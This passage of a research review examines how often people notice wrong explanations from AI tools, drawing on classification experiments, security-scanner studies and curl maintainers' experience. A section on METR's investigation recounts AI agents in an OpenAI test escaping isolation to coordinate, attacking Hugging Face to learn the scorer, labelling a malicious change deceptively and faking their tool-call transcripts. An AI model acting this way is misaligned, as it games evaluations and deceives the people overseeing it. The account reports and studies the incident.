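The result for explanations in words is just as ambiguous. Non-experts followed right advice about equally often whether or not the description was accurate. They may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them, such as a head wrongly described as grey, and accepted the answer anyway. We can't tell which from how often they followed the advice, just as we can't infer a developer's detection rate from their action rate.

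Morrison and colleagues did not report asking participants whether any explanation was wrong. At the end, they asked all 136 people when they would prefer a confident or a cautious tone, and nine mentioned the correctness or quality of the explanations. One wrote that confident wording would be better if the "similar" photos really showed the correct species, so at least one person seems to have noticed the mismatched images. These answers can't be used to estimate how many people noticed errors, because the question was about tone and others may have noticed without mentioning it.

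### What people carry into later work

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether people learn something false from a wrong explanation and apply it in later work. They asked 160 participants to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. They then classified 12 with one of four kinds of support, and finally six more alone.

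The AI's answers were always right. Its explanations, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, were all correct for one group of 40 people and all wrong for another. The wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. Participants could not find the error by looking at the building, but they could find it by clicking a button that showed the style descriptions again. The error in the cache example is hard to spot for a similar reason.

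The table gives the average share of buildings that each group classified correctly. The first column is calculated from the final scores and gains that Spitzer and colleagues report.

| Support | Alone, before | With support | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| **Answer only** | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| **Answer and correct explanation** | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
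| **Answer and wrong explanation** | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had AI support, people given wrong explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones. The AI was always right, so every mistake was a rejection of right advice. People rejected it in 14% of cases with wrong explanations, compared with 7.5% with correct ones. This is again a change in reliance. Some participants may have noticed that an explanation was wrong and distrusted the answer, while others may have found the explanation less convincing without noticing the error.

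Spitzer and colleagues emphasise their claim that wrong explanations later impaired people's ability to do the task alone. They call this a misinformation effect, after the finding that misleading information can distort a person's memory of an event. The data support this claim only weakly. In the final test, the group with wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than the group with correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The group with correct explanations had also started almost 7 points ahead. The two groups' improvement differed by only 2.5 points, and both learned more than people who had no AI.

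The paper also reports that scores fell most, by 22.7 points, after the researchers removed wrong explanations, compared with 22.5 points for people who had seen answers alone and 20 for those who had seen correct explanations. Most of this fall comes from losing advice that was always right, and the difference between the wrong-explanation and answer-only groups is negligible.

There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected how well people could describe the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model marked the descriptions against the true characteristics. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of two people. The average score was 54.6% after wrong explanations, 60.0% after correct ones and 62.4% after answers alone. Only the gap between wrong explanations and answers alone was statistically significant after correction for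 multiple tests. This gap suggests that people understood the styles better with no explanation than with a wrong one.

Like a developer's patch, these descriptions show what a person came to believe. A low score may reflect a false belief, a vague memory or little effort, so the scores don't give a detection rate. Spitzer and colleagues don't report asking participants whether the explanations were wrong. They asked about trust in the AI, which averaged 47% of the scale in the group whose 12 explanations were all wrong and 49% in the group whose explanations were all correct. The gap might have been larger if many people had noticed the errors, though they may have kept their trust because the answers seemed right.

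### How wrong an explanation has to be

In the bird and building experiments, an explanation was either right or wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied correctness in four steps. They showed 200 people curves that rose and fell at random, each with a peak or a valley hidden in it. A simulated AI put curves with a peak in Class A and curves with a valley in Class B. The explanation was a coloured band marking the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the class.

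The hidden feature covered 30 of the curve's 200 points. In the most accurate condition, the band marked the whole feature, apart from some random blurring. In the other three conditions, the researchers shifted the band sideways so that it overlapped 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. A 70% overlap means a shift of nine points. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the band to know where to look.

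Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 curves and learned the answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, and this second set gave the main result. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| **85%** | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| **70%** | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
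| **55%** | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, people did clearly worse than with a fully accurate band. Reducing the overlap to 55% made practically no further difference, since they were already close to guessing. The result at 85% is inconclusive. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 points, but the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points.

The averages combine very different individual scores. With a fully accurate band, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others were near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody predicted more than 75% correctly. Less accurate explanations reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, and the rest had been guessing even with the accurate band.

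The shifted band helped surprisingly little, given that it covered 70% of the feature. Baer and colleagues cannot tell whether it contained too little information or drew attention to the wrong part of the curve. The result suggests that a scanner finding that points close to the fault may sometimes help no more than one that points further away. But a developer can read the surrounding code, whereas these participants had only an unlabelled curve.

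Baer and colleagues judged whether an explanation was "correct" by comparing the band with what had actually decided the AI's answer, so "correct" in this study means what *faithful* means for a security tool. The simulated AI was never wrong, so a faithful explanation was also a correct one. They suggest varying faithfulness and correctness separately in future work.

The experiment measured neither reliance nor detection. In the second set of curves, participants did not see the AI's answer, so they had no advice to follow. Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used and how good the explanations seemed, but did not report asking whether the band was in the wrong place. The ratings suggest that many people were unaware of a problem. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although their predictions were barely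 better than chance. With a fully accurate band, 59% agreed.

Some people also predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 who predicted well with a fully accurate band, 12 named the rule correctly, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Similarly, asking reviewers to describe a defect could underestimate how much they understand, especially if the defect is hard to put into words.

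### Do people explain the error away?

People who notice a flaw in an explanation may look for a reading that makes it fit the right answer rather than reject it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, state as an established result that when the AI is right but its explanation is flawed, most participants do not immediately doubt the judgement but "attempt to reconcile the erroneous explanation".

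Someone who accepts that the bird is a Cerulean Warbler might reconcile this with the wrong explanation by deciding that its blue head looks a bit grey in the photograph.

The claim comes from the tutoring study's review of earlier work, not from its own results. The review gives no number and cites a 2023 paper by Morrison, Shin and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*. In the 2023 study, people assessed building damage in satellite images using explanations that other people had written but that the researchers presented as an AI's. Its conclusion is narrower than the claim, warning that causal explanations may lead to incorrect rationalisations when the AI assesses the damage correctly but points to the wrong place.

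That is very close to a scanner that flags a vulnerable function but points to the wrong line, so the result is relevant even in its narrower form. But "may lead to" rationalisations is a weaker claim than "most participants", and it concerns only one type of explanation, so it would be wrong to cite the claim as a measured rate. The bird study gives it mixed support. People followed right advice about as often with wrong descriptions as with correct ones, but less often when the example images were wrong.

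Reconciliation would also make detection harder to define. A person who thinks "the head isn't really grey, but I see what it means" has noticed the error and then excused it, and might well answer no if asked whether the explanation was wrong. To catch this, a study would have to record what people think as they read, or ask them what is wrong with the explanation before asking whether it is wrong at all.

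Chen and colleagues measured how written reasons affect reliance on AI advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them verdicts, 80% of which were right, and in some conditions also gave its reasoning. The study did not separate right from wrong reasoning, or report asking participants to judge it, so it doesn't show how often people notice wrong explanations.

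People spent about 10 to 12 seconds on each item when the AI gave its reasoning, compared with 6 or 7 seconds when it gave only a verdict. They also followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right. When the verdict was wrong, tutors made the same mistake in 66% of cases with the verdict alone and in 75% with reasoning. For the other participants, the share rose from 76% to 80%. Both groups were wrong on just over half of these items even without AI, so not all of these errors came from following it. When the verdict was right, reasoning cut the tutors' errors from 21% to 16% and the others' from 13% to 12%.

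The extra four or five seconds suggest that participants read the explanations. Checking them should also have reduced errors on the wrong verdicts, but participants made more.

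## Studies of developers and security analysts

Developers and security analysts usually know their material better than someone identifying birds from photographs, and they can check an explanation against the code. But no published experiment appears to have measured how often these professionals notice a mismatched explanation attached to a real security finding. Liu and Gao planted false notes in vulnerability reviews, but their reviewers were language models. Chang and DeLozier (2025), in *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI*, plan to compare ordinary scanner warnings with warnings that a model has explained, but no group in their design gets wrong explanations.

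Existing studies measure whether people like explanations, judge findings correctly or choose the right repair, but not whether they notice when an explanation is wrong. In the closest experiment, programmers judged statements about code and caught about half of the false ones.

### Reasons and yes-or-no decisions

The largest test of adding reasons to a warning concerns phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A third of the employees saw no warning, another third saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and the rest saw a detailed warning that also listed reasons, such as a link that led to a different address from the one displayed. Each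 group received about 39,300 emails.

| Warning | Clicks | Share of emails | Dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| **Short** | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| **Detailed** | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

Both warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds. Employees who saw the reasons clicked about 10% less often than those who saw only the short warning, but this difference was not statistically significant.

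Lain and colleagues' result suggests that people who only have to decide whether to click respond mainly to the alarm. If so, a wrong reason given with a justified alarm would barely change the number of clicks, though their study did not test wrong reasons.

Security analysts read alerts routinely and may pay more attention to the reasons given. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Their accuracy was 65% with a bar showing the AI's confidence, 71% with a rationale of two or three sentences, 78% with a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional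 rationale.

In Rajhans's study, participants handled alerts fastest with written rationales, at 16.7 seconds per alert, compared with 21.2 seconds with counterfactuals. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, but gives no rate and did not test wrong rationales separately. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the AI, so a high score doesn't show that they trusted it only when it was right.

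Counterfactuals might help expose an unfaithful explanation. One example was that an alert would get lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. For some alerts, participants could change such details with a slider and see whether the recommendation changed. This tests whether the AI relied on the stated reason, but an analyst would still have to check whether the address was dangerous.

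### People preferred the explanations but judged no better

Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, studied explanations of real scanner output. Their tool, SAFE, is a plug-in for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. A conventional scanner finds the vulnerabilities, and a language model only explains them.

They first compared a prototype of SAFE with Qodana, a scanner plug-in that shows messages without a model's explanation. The prototype sent the scanner's warning and the surrounding code to GPT-4 in a single request. In an online survey, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots from both tools and judged whether the reported vulnerabilities were real.

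The 20 participants gave the prototype an average clarity rating of 4.45 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.45 for Qodana, and 13 of them preferred the prototype. But they were about equally accurate with both tools, classifying 41% of warnings correctly with the prototype and 40% with Qodana. The ten who used the prototype first got 52% right with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who used Qodana first got 30% right with the prototype and 24% with Qodana.

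Johnson and colleagues conclude that the order of the tools mattered more than the tools themselves. But the two groups were made up of different people, and one group may have been better at the task. With ten people in each group, the study could not have detected a modest benefit from the explanations.

The prototype's explanations followed a fixed structure that included a cause and a remedy, which assumes the code has a flaw. Johnson and colleagues found that this structure sometimes led the model to explain false alarms as if they were real flaws. Some participants also noticed explanations that contradicted the scanner's verdict. Johnson and colleagues attribute both problems to the model having seen only an isolated piece of code.

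They therefore redesigned SAFE around an agent that can search the whole project. Before it writes anything, the agent must look up the definition of the rule that fired, read the flagged code, and read both ends of the path along which the scanner traced the data. This should help prevent explanations that go beyond what a rule tested, such as the Django message about unvalidated passwords.

The redesign may not stop the agent from justifying false alarms. The agent must explain the scanner's verdict without giving its own, and the required format still includes what an attacker would gain and how an attack would work. A model that follows these instructions has no obvious place to write that the scanner is wrong.

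### Explanations tied to the code and the rule

In their second experiment, Johnson and colleagues compared the redesigned SAFE with its earlier version. The 24 participants included ten software developers, and 14 of the 24 had never used a security scanner. Each person used one version on five findings and the other on five different ones, with 15 minutes for each set. Five of the ten findings were false alarms. The findings came from an unpublished web application, so its code was very unlikely to be in the models' training data.

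For each finding, participants decided whether it was real and proposed a fix. Two coders then rated the fixes for real flaws on a four-level scale, without knowing which version each participant had used.

| | Earlier version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdicts** | 46% | 53% |
| **Correct fixes for real flaws** | 19% | 41% |
| **Time to a verdict** | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
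| **Usability score (out of 100)** | 77.3 | 85.0 |

Only the difference in usability was statistically significant. The paper's abstract states that the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the redesigned version, but the 2.6 actually refers to the odds of a higher rating on the four-level scale. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.93 to 7.09, includes 1, which would mean no difference. The coders rated fixes for only 64 findings. If each version had 32, the percentages correspond to 6 and 13 correct fixes.

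The result for verdicts is even less certain. Participants completed only 124 of the 240 findings, usually two or three in each set. One set was also much harder than the other (41% correct verdicts compared with 64%). Johnson and colleagues call the result uninformative and do not claim that the two versions were equally good.

The two versions also differed in layout, text and the way the model produced its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether tying explanations to the code improved the fixes. When asked in interviews what had made the difference, participants mostly mentioned how the explanations were organised, such as the short summary and fixed sections.

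Trust rose by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. In the interviews, some participants said the links to the code made a finding easier to understand but no more believable, and 20 of the 24 wanted the developer to make the final judgement. However, participants' own reading of the code was not a reliable check against wrong explanations. Even with "unsure" answers excluded, their verdicts were right only 56% of the time with the earlier version and 63% with the redesigned one.

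### What a fix can reveal

As with the patches for `get_conn_text`, a fix can show which cause a developer believed in when the accept-or-reject decision does not. One of the flaws in the SAFE experiment was path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name containing `../` to reach files outside the folder the program should be using. The standard fix is to work out the full path and check that it is inside the allowed folder. If an explanation blamed a missing login check, a developer who believed it would add a login check instead, and an attacker with an account could still reach those files.

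Fixes are still imperfect evidence of what a developer believed. Developers may write a bad fix after reading a good explanation because they are inexperienced, or, if experienced, apply the standard repair from habit without reading the explanation. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare fixes for the same flaw after correct and wrong explanations. Johnson and colleagues did not vary correctness, so the better fixes could reflect more accurate explanations, clearer ones or chance.

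### What developers take from a scanner's message

Tests of prewritten scanner messages also show that developers struggle to choose the right repair. In *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) gave 132 people four short Java programs, each with one vulnerability, and asked them to pick the correct repair from four options. One group read the scanner SpotBugs's messages about the programs, another read SonarQube's, and a control group learned only which line was vulnerable.

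In the SpotBugs group, 67% of participants chose at least one wrong repair, compared with 86% of the SonarQube group and 96% of the control group. These shares make the participants look worse than they were, because someone with a 75% chance of getting each question right would still make at least one mistake in four questions 68% of the time. SpotBugs's messages significantly improved the answers, while the result for SonarQube was inconclusive. Experience mattered more than either tool. People with at least six years of software development experience had about four times the odds of answering correctly as those with at most one year.

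Participants had the most trouble with a program that printed the details of an error, which could expose sensitive data to anyone able to read the logs. SonarQube's message included a stock example of a fix that used a logger (a component that records events), but none of the four answer choices looked like that example. Tahaei and colleagues suspect that the mismatch confused some participants. When asked what would happen if they ignored the warning, 27 participants who had read a scanner's message gave consequences unrelated to security, such as harder debugging.

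Another program encrypted data with RC2, an obsolete method that attackers can break. SpotBugs's message had a title about data integrity, or protection against tampering, and its example code used HMAC, which detects tampering. Among participants who had read a scanner's message, eight answers called the flaw a data integrity problem and ten proposed HMAC. Nobody in the control group gave either answer. Adding only HMAC would leave the data encrypted with RC2.

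The integrity message may well have described the code correctly, but it appears to have influenced what some participants thought the problem was. A message that gave a false cause could presumably do the same.

Four participants said they didn't understand the encryption flaw, but all four picked the right fix. Picking the right fix from a list is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than proposing one from scratch, as participants did in the SAFE experiment.

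### When the explanation contradicts the fix

Developers sometimes notice when a tool's statements are inconsistent. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) watched 17 Microsoft developers use DeepVulGuard, an AI vulnerability tool in their code editor, on projects they worked on or knew well. A small model flagged suspicious code, then GPT-4 filtered the alerts and explained the ones it kept. A separate request to GPT-4 produced a suggested fix.

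Of the developers' comments on the explanations, 35% were positive, 42% were complaints that the text was too long, and 11% were complaints that it was too broad to be useful. Another 11% were about a conflict between an explanation and its suggested fix. In one case, the explanation warned against using `btoa`, a JavaScript function that encodes text in a way anyone can reverse, but the suggested fix used it.

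The 11% is a share of comments, so it doesn't measure how many explanations conflicted with their fixes or how many of those conflicts the developers missed. Some developers did catch this kind of error without being prompted.

A contradiction like this is easy to catch because both halves are on the screen, and the developer can see that they disagree without knowing which is right. When an explanation gives a plausible but wrong cause and the fix matches it, the developer has no such clue. In `get_conn_text`, for example, a fix that replaced `sprintf` would agree with the explanation that wrongly blamed it.

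Steenhoek and colleagues suggest preventing contradictions by giving the explanation to the model that writes the fix. This would make the tool less confusing, but it could also remove a warning sign. A model given the explanation that `sprintf` was at fault would probably repair `sprintf`. Without the explanation, it might repair `strncpy` instead, and the disagreement would give the developer a reason to look more closely.

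Developers also caught errors by using their knowledge of their own systems. In one case, DeepVulGuard flagged code that redirected users to another web page, on the grounds that an attacker might control the address. The developer knew that the address came from an internal database that attackers could not change. Both the verdict and the reason were wrong, and an outside reviewer who saw only that function could not have refuted them.

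Some developers may not read an explanation closely enough to notice a mistake. One participant usually stopped after a line or two and preferred to work out the problem from the suggested fix. A wrong explanation might do such a reader little harm if the fix was right, but a wrong fix could mislead them even with a correct explanation.

### Where reviewers look

An explanation also directs attention to a place in the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted quality problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from either a ChatGPT review or a review that correctly listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

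Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Developers given either kind of ready-made review mostly focused on the places it mentioned, while unaided reviewers commented on a much wider range. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found a larger number of minor problems than unaided reviewers, but not of serious ones.

This is what one would expect from automation bias. The developers checked the tool's comments but were less inclined to search for problems it had left out. Even the complete and correct review saved them no time, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to the work of interpreting the comments and checking them against the code.

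Charoenwet and colleagues hoped that a nearby warning, even an irrelevant one, might make reviewers more alert to security in general. Tufano and colleagues' results make that less likely, at least when the real flaw is some distance from the flagged code. But Tufano and colleagues planted no wrong comments, and their 89% figure measures how often reviewers acted, so it can't be read as a detection rate.

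### Mismatched comments beside code

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, planted mismatched comments in an experiment on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result and raise an error if it isn't. Two-thirds of the 86 Python programmers who took part were professional developers. Each person saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. The researchers told them to assume that the function itself was right.

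Most assertions came with an English comment describing what they checked. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some were too strict, some were too loose, and some both added and omitted conditions. One function, `common`, returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The correct assertion checked for duplicates, but the too-loose version of its comment did not mention them.

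Programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions, but also 26% of the correct ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Only 10% caught the wrong assertion for `common`, which would fail if the first list contained a shared element twice.

A wrong assertion is a false claim about sound code, so the 49% is a kind of detection rate, but it probably doesn't apply to security findings. An assertion is precise and a programmer can test it with an example, so its errors are easier to prove than those in a prose account of a vulnerability. The participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, while a reviewer with a queue of findings may not be looking for any.

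The comments did not help overall. Programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly with comments that were too loose, and 63% with no comment. Kaufman and Murali report no significance test for this difference, but accuracy was significantly lower with loose comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Programmers were also more confident with loose comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the drop in accuracy needs replication.

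They report no similar drop for comments that were too strict or that mixed both errors. One possible reason is that a comment that is too loose can be entirely true, so the reader has no false statement to catch. If so, a vulnerability explanation that leaves out an essential step would be hard to catch for the same reason.

Kaufman and Murali did not ask participants whether a comment matched its assertion, so the experiment does not show how often they noticed a mismatch. Participants spent 105 to 115 seconds on an item with a comment and 94 seconds on one without, which suggests that they read the comments.

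In a follow-up, ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the English description first, then the code to confirm it. This works well when each part of the description can be matched to the code, because a missing part stands out. It works less well when the claim is true of the code but does not describe the flaw, as in `get_conn_text`.

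## Reports from maintainers and investigators

Evidence from real use comes from people who relied on a tool's reports and later described what had gone wrong, not from tests that plant wrong explanations and count how many people catch them. The two fullest accounts are METR's investigation of a hacking incident and the blog posts of curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. These accounts illustrate how wrong explanations come to light, but they can't show how common they are.

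### An investigation delegated to AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into software through a specified vulnerability. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

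OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credit. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". The agents produced well over a thousand pages, so the investigators were in much the same position as a reviewer with a very long list of findings.

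In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and labelled the change "isolated diagnostics". METR judges an analysis agent's write-up of the episode "substantially misleading" because it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the concern, because the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board.

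This case is close to a correct verdict with a mismatched explanation, and the second model made the explanation worse. A reader of only the two write-ups would have seen disagreement over whether a fairly mild account was too harsh.

Other errors were more ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten hits, but only three to six were genuine.

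A classifier also had trouble distinguishing messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts. This sensibly avoided false precision, but the merged category, like the broad weakness classes in the scanner audits, is more often right because it covers more.

The most serious miss was that the first search for deception did not detect agents faking their own tool calls. Some agents had learned to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators discovered the trick in follow-up work and ran a new search, which found faked calls in at least 96 transcripts. That search also missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board.

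The faked calls METR found were small, obvious tests. But an explanation based on a faked transcript could match every line of it and still be wrong about what the agent did.

### What the investigators could check

The investigators had good checks for claims with a known answer. Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so analysis agents helped build a method that used clock readings in the text to estimate when each action happened. In about 139,000 tests, the investigators hid a known time and compared it with the estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions.

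The investigators checked the completeness of their data by picking random messages and having an agent look for the transcript that each came from. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, the agent traced three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. The first search therefore missed at least half of the messages it could have traced, though the numbers are very small.

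The investigators did much less to check claims about the agents' motives. Analysis agents labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack at its peak, and tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. METR had no time to inspect these labels in detail and warns that they may contain errors. The investigators also could not read enough of the transcript to verify what had happened in some of the episodes METR describes.

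The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. An analysis agent had usually selected the transcript parts, though the investigators also read some at random. Reading a selected passage can reveal a false description of it, but not what the agent missed elsewhere.

METR expects its analysis to contain other errors it has not caught. It also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, lied in its analysis, though the investigators noticed no such case. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found, but say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Hall and Thompson quote several of these doubts to motivate their own test, which scored only verdicts.

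### Invented flaws and real ones in curl

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written with AI. About 5% of all reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. His examples include the title "Buffer overflow in strcpy", which sounds plausible to anyone who knows that `strcpy` is risky.

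Three or four members of curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a report of an invented flaw could take 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026.

The security team caught these errors, but the people who submitted the reports often missed them. Stenberg thinks many of them believed they were helping. They had presumably read a fluent explanation of a flaw and found it convincing, so these reports are some of the few visible examples of people failing to notice a wrong explanation.

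In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stenberg reports in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the list led to about 50 fixes and contained remarkably few complete false positives. By May 2026, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes. In *ignore the slop*, he writes that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, and that AI-written reports are now usually accurate but far too long.

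### Right about a defect, wrong about the cause or severity

In one finding from 2025, an AI tool identified a real problem in curl but misidentified its cause. A comment in the code described an argument of the function `Curl_resolv` as optional, but the function always wrote to the location the argument pointed to, so a caller that left it out would crash the program. The tool's report said the code was wrong because it did not match the comment. The maintainers concluded that the argument was never optional and corrected the comment.

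Stenberg rightly counts this as a good catch, since the comment and the code did conflict. A developer who followed the report literally would have added code to handle a missing argument, which would probably have been harmless but unnecessary. Stenberg also warns that outdated comments can cause such tools to report problems that don't exist. The model that misread `evict_entry` made a similar mistake.

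Disagreements about severity are easier to find. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl a list of 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | 5 |
| **Bug, but not a vulnerability** | 36 |
| **Not a bug** | 3 |
| **Completely wrong** | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but the maintainers treated 36 of these as ordinary bugs, not the security flaws it had claimed. Part of the disagreement arose because curl had been raising its threshold for even the lowest severity rating.

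If the maintainers had followed the "completely wrong" finding, they would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability the finding warned about.

An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, in May 2026, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports that after several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

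People disagree about severity too. Stenberg (2024) complained in his weekly email that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had rated a flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10, when his team had rated it low.

curl now handles reports of low and medium severity in public, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* Stenberg invites outsiders to challenge the team's ratings. One reporter had already done so over a bug in how curl matches a website's name to its security certificate. The maintainers had fixed the bug and added tests for it, but declined to list it as a vulnerability because an attack would need a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026.

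Severity errors may be easy to find partly because maintainers have to rate every report themselves, so any disagreement is recorded. Stenberg's table of verdicts has no entry for whether the stated cause was right, so a report of a real bug with the wrong cause could still be among the 41. He mentions that a few of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to analyse the report and write the fix. Some of the unsuitable patches could have resulted from a wrong cause, and others from too little information about curl's design.

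Stenberg also asks reporters for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. A reproducer helps test the explanation as well as the verdict. If a developer repairs the stated cause and the reproducer still triggers the flaw, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. A developer who replaced `sprintf` in `get_conn_text` would find that the out-of-bounds read was still there. If the reproducer stops working, this is only weaker evidence that the explanation was right, because the repair may have blocked just one way of reaching the flaw. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports now often include good reproducers.

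### Comments that lead to code changes

Many projects use AI tools to comment on pull requests, which are proposed code changes. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 22,000 of these comments, made by 16 tools in 178 projects, to find out whether developers act on them. They used a language model to help decide whether developers had addressed each comment.

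The tools' success varied widely. Developers were more likely to change the code when a comment was short, contained a code snippet, or came from a review that someone had requested manually. Comments from tools that review each block of changed lines separately were also more likely to lead to changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites other studies in which AI reviewers sometimes saved effort but could also add comments without making reviews faster.

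Sun and colleagues measured whether developers addressed a comment, an action rate that doesn't show whether the comment was right. A short comment with a ready-made snippet is easy to accept, so developers may not check the reason behind it. A comment can also prompt a developer to look at the code and fix something else nearby. If a developer follows a wrong comment exactly, the change will look like a success. For example, if curl's maintainers had accepted the backwards OSS Scanner patch, it would have counted in the tool's favour under this kind of measure.

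How much an acceptance reveals depends on how much more readily developers accept right comments than wrong ones:

odds that an accepted comment is right = odds that any comment is right × (acceptance rate of right comments ÷ acceptance rate of wrong comments)

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 comments are right, and developers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They accept 420 right comments and 150 wrong ones, so about 74% of the accepted comments are right, compared with 70% of all comments. If developers accepted both kinds equally often, acceptance would be no evidence that a comment was right.

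A rejected comment may still be correct. Only about a quarter of the items on Rogers's first list led to a fix, but many of the others described minor issues that the maintainers didn't consider worth fixing.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Stenberg writes that when AI review tools are wrong about a pull request, "the comment is easily dismissed". This can only describe comments that someone recognised as wrong. A maintainer who believes a wrong comment and changes the code remembers the tool as helpful and doesn't report the error.

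None of the cases above shows how many wrong explanations went unnoticed. METR can list the errors that its investigators caught, and curl's maintainers can describe the reports they rejected, but if an investigator has caught ten wrong explanations, there may have been 11 in total or 1,000. The number caught depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how carefully reviewers check, so a short list of errors could mean that the tool is good or that nobody checked.

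A method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed. Two people independently check the same sample of explanations. Suppose the first finds 20 wrong ones, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person has then caught half of the first person's 20. If the second person also caught half of all the errors, the sample contains 30. The two found 25 different errors, so they missed about five.

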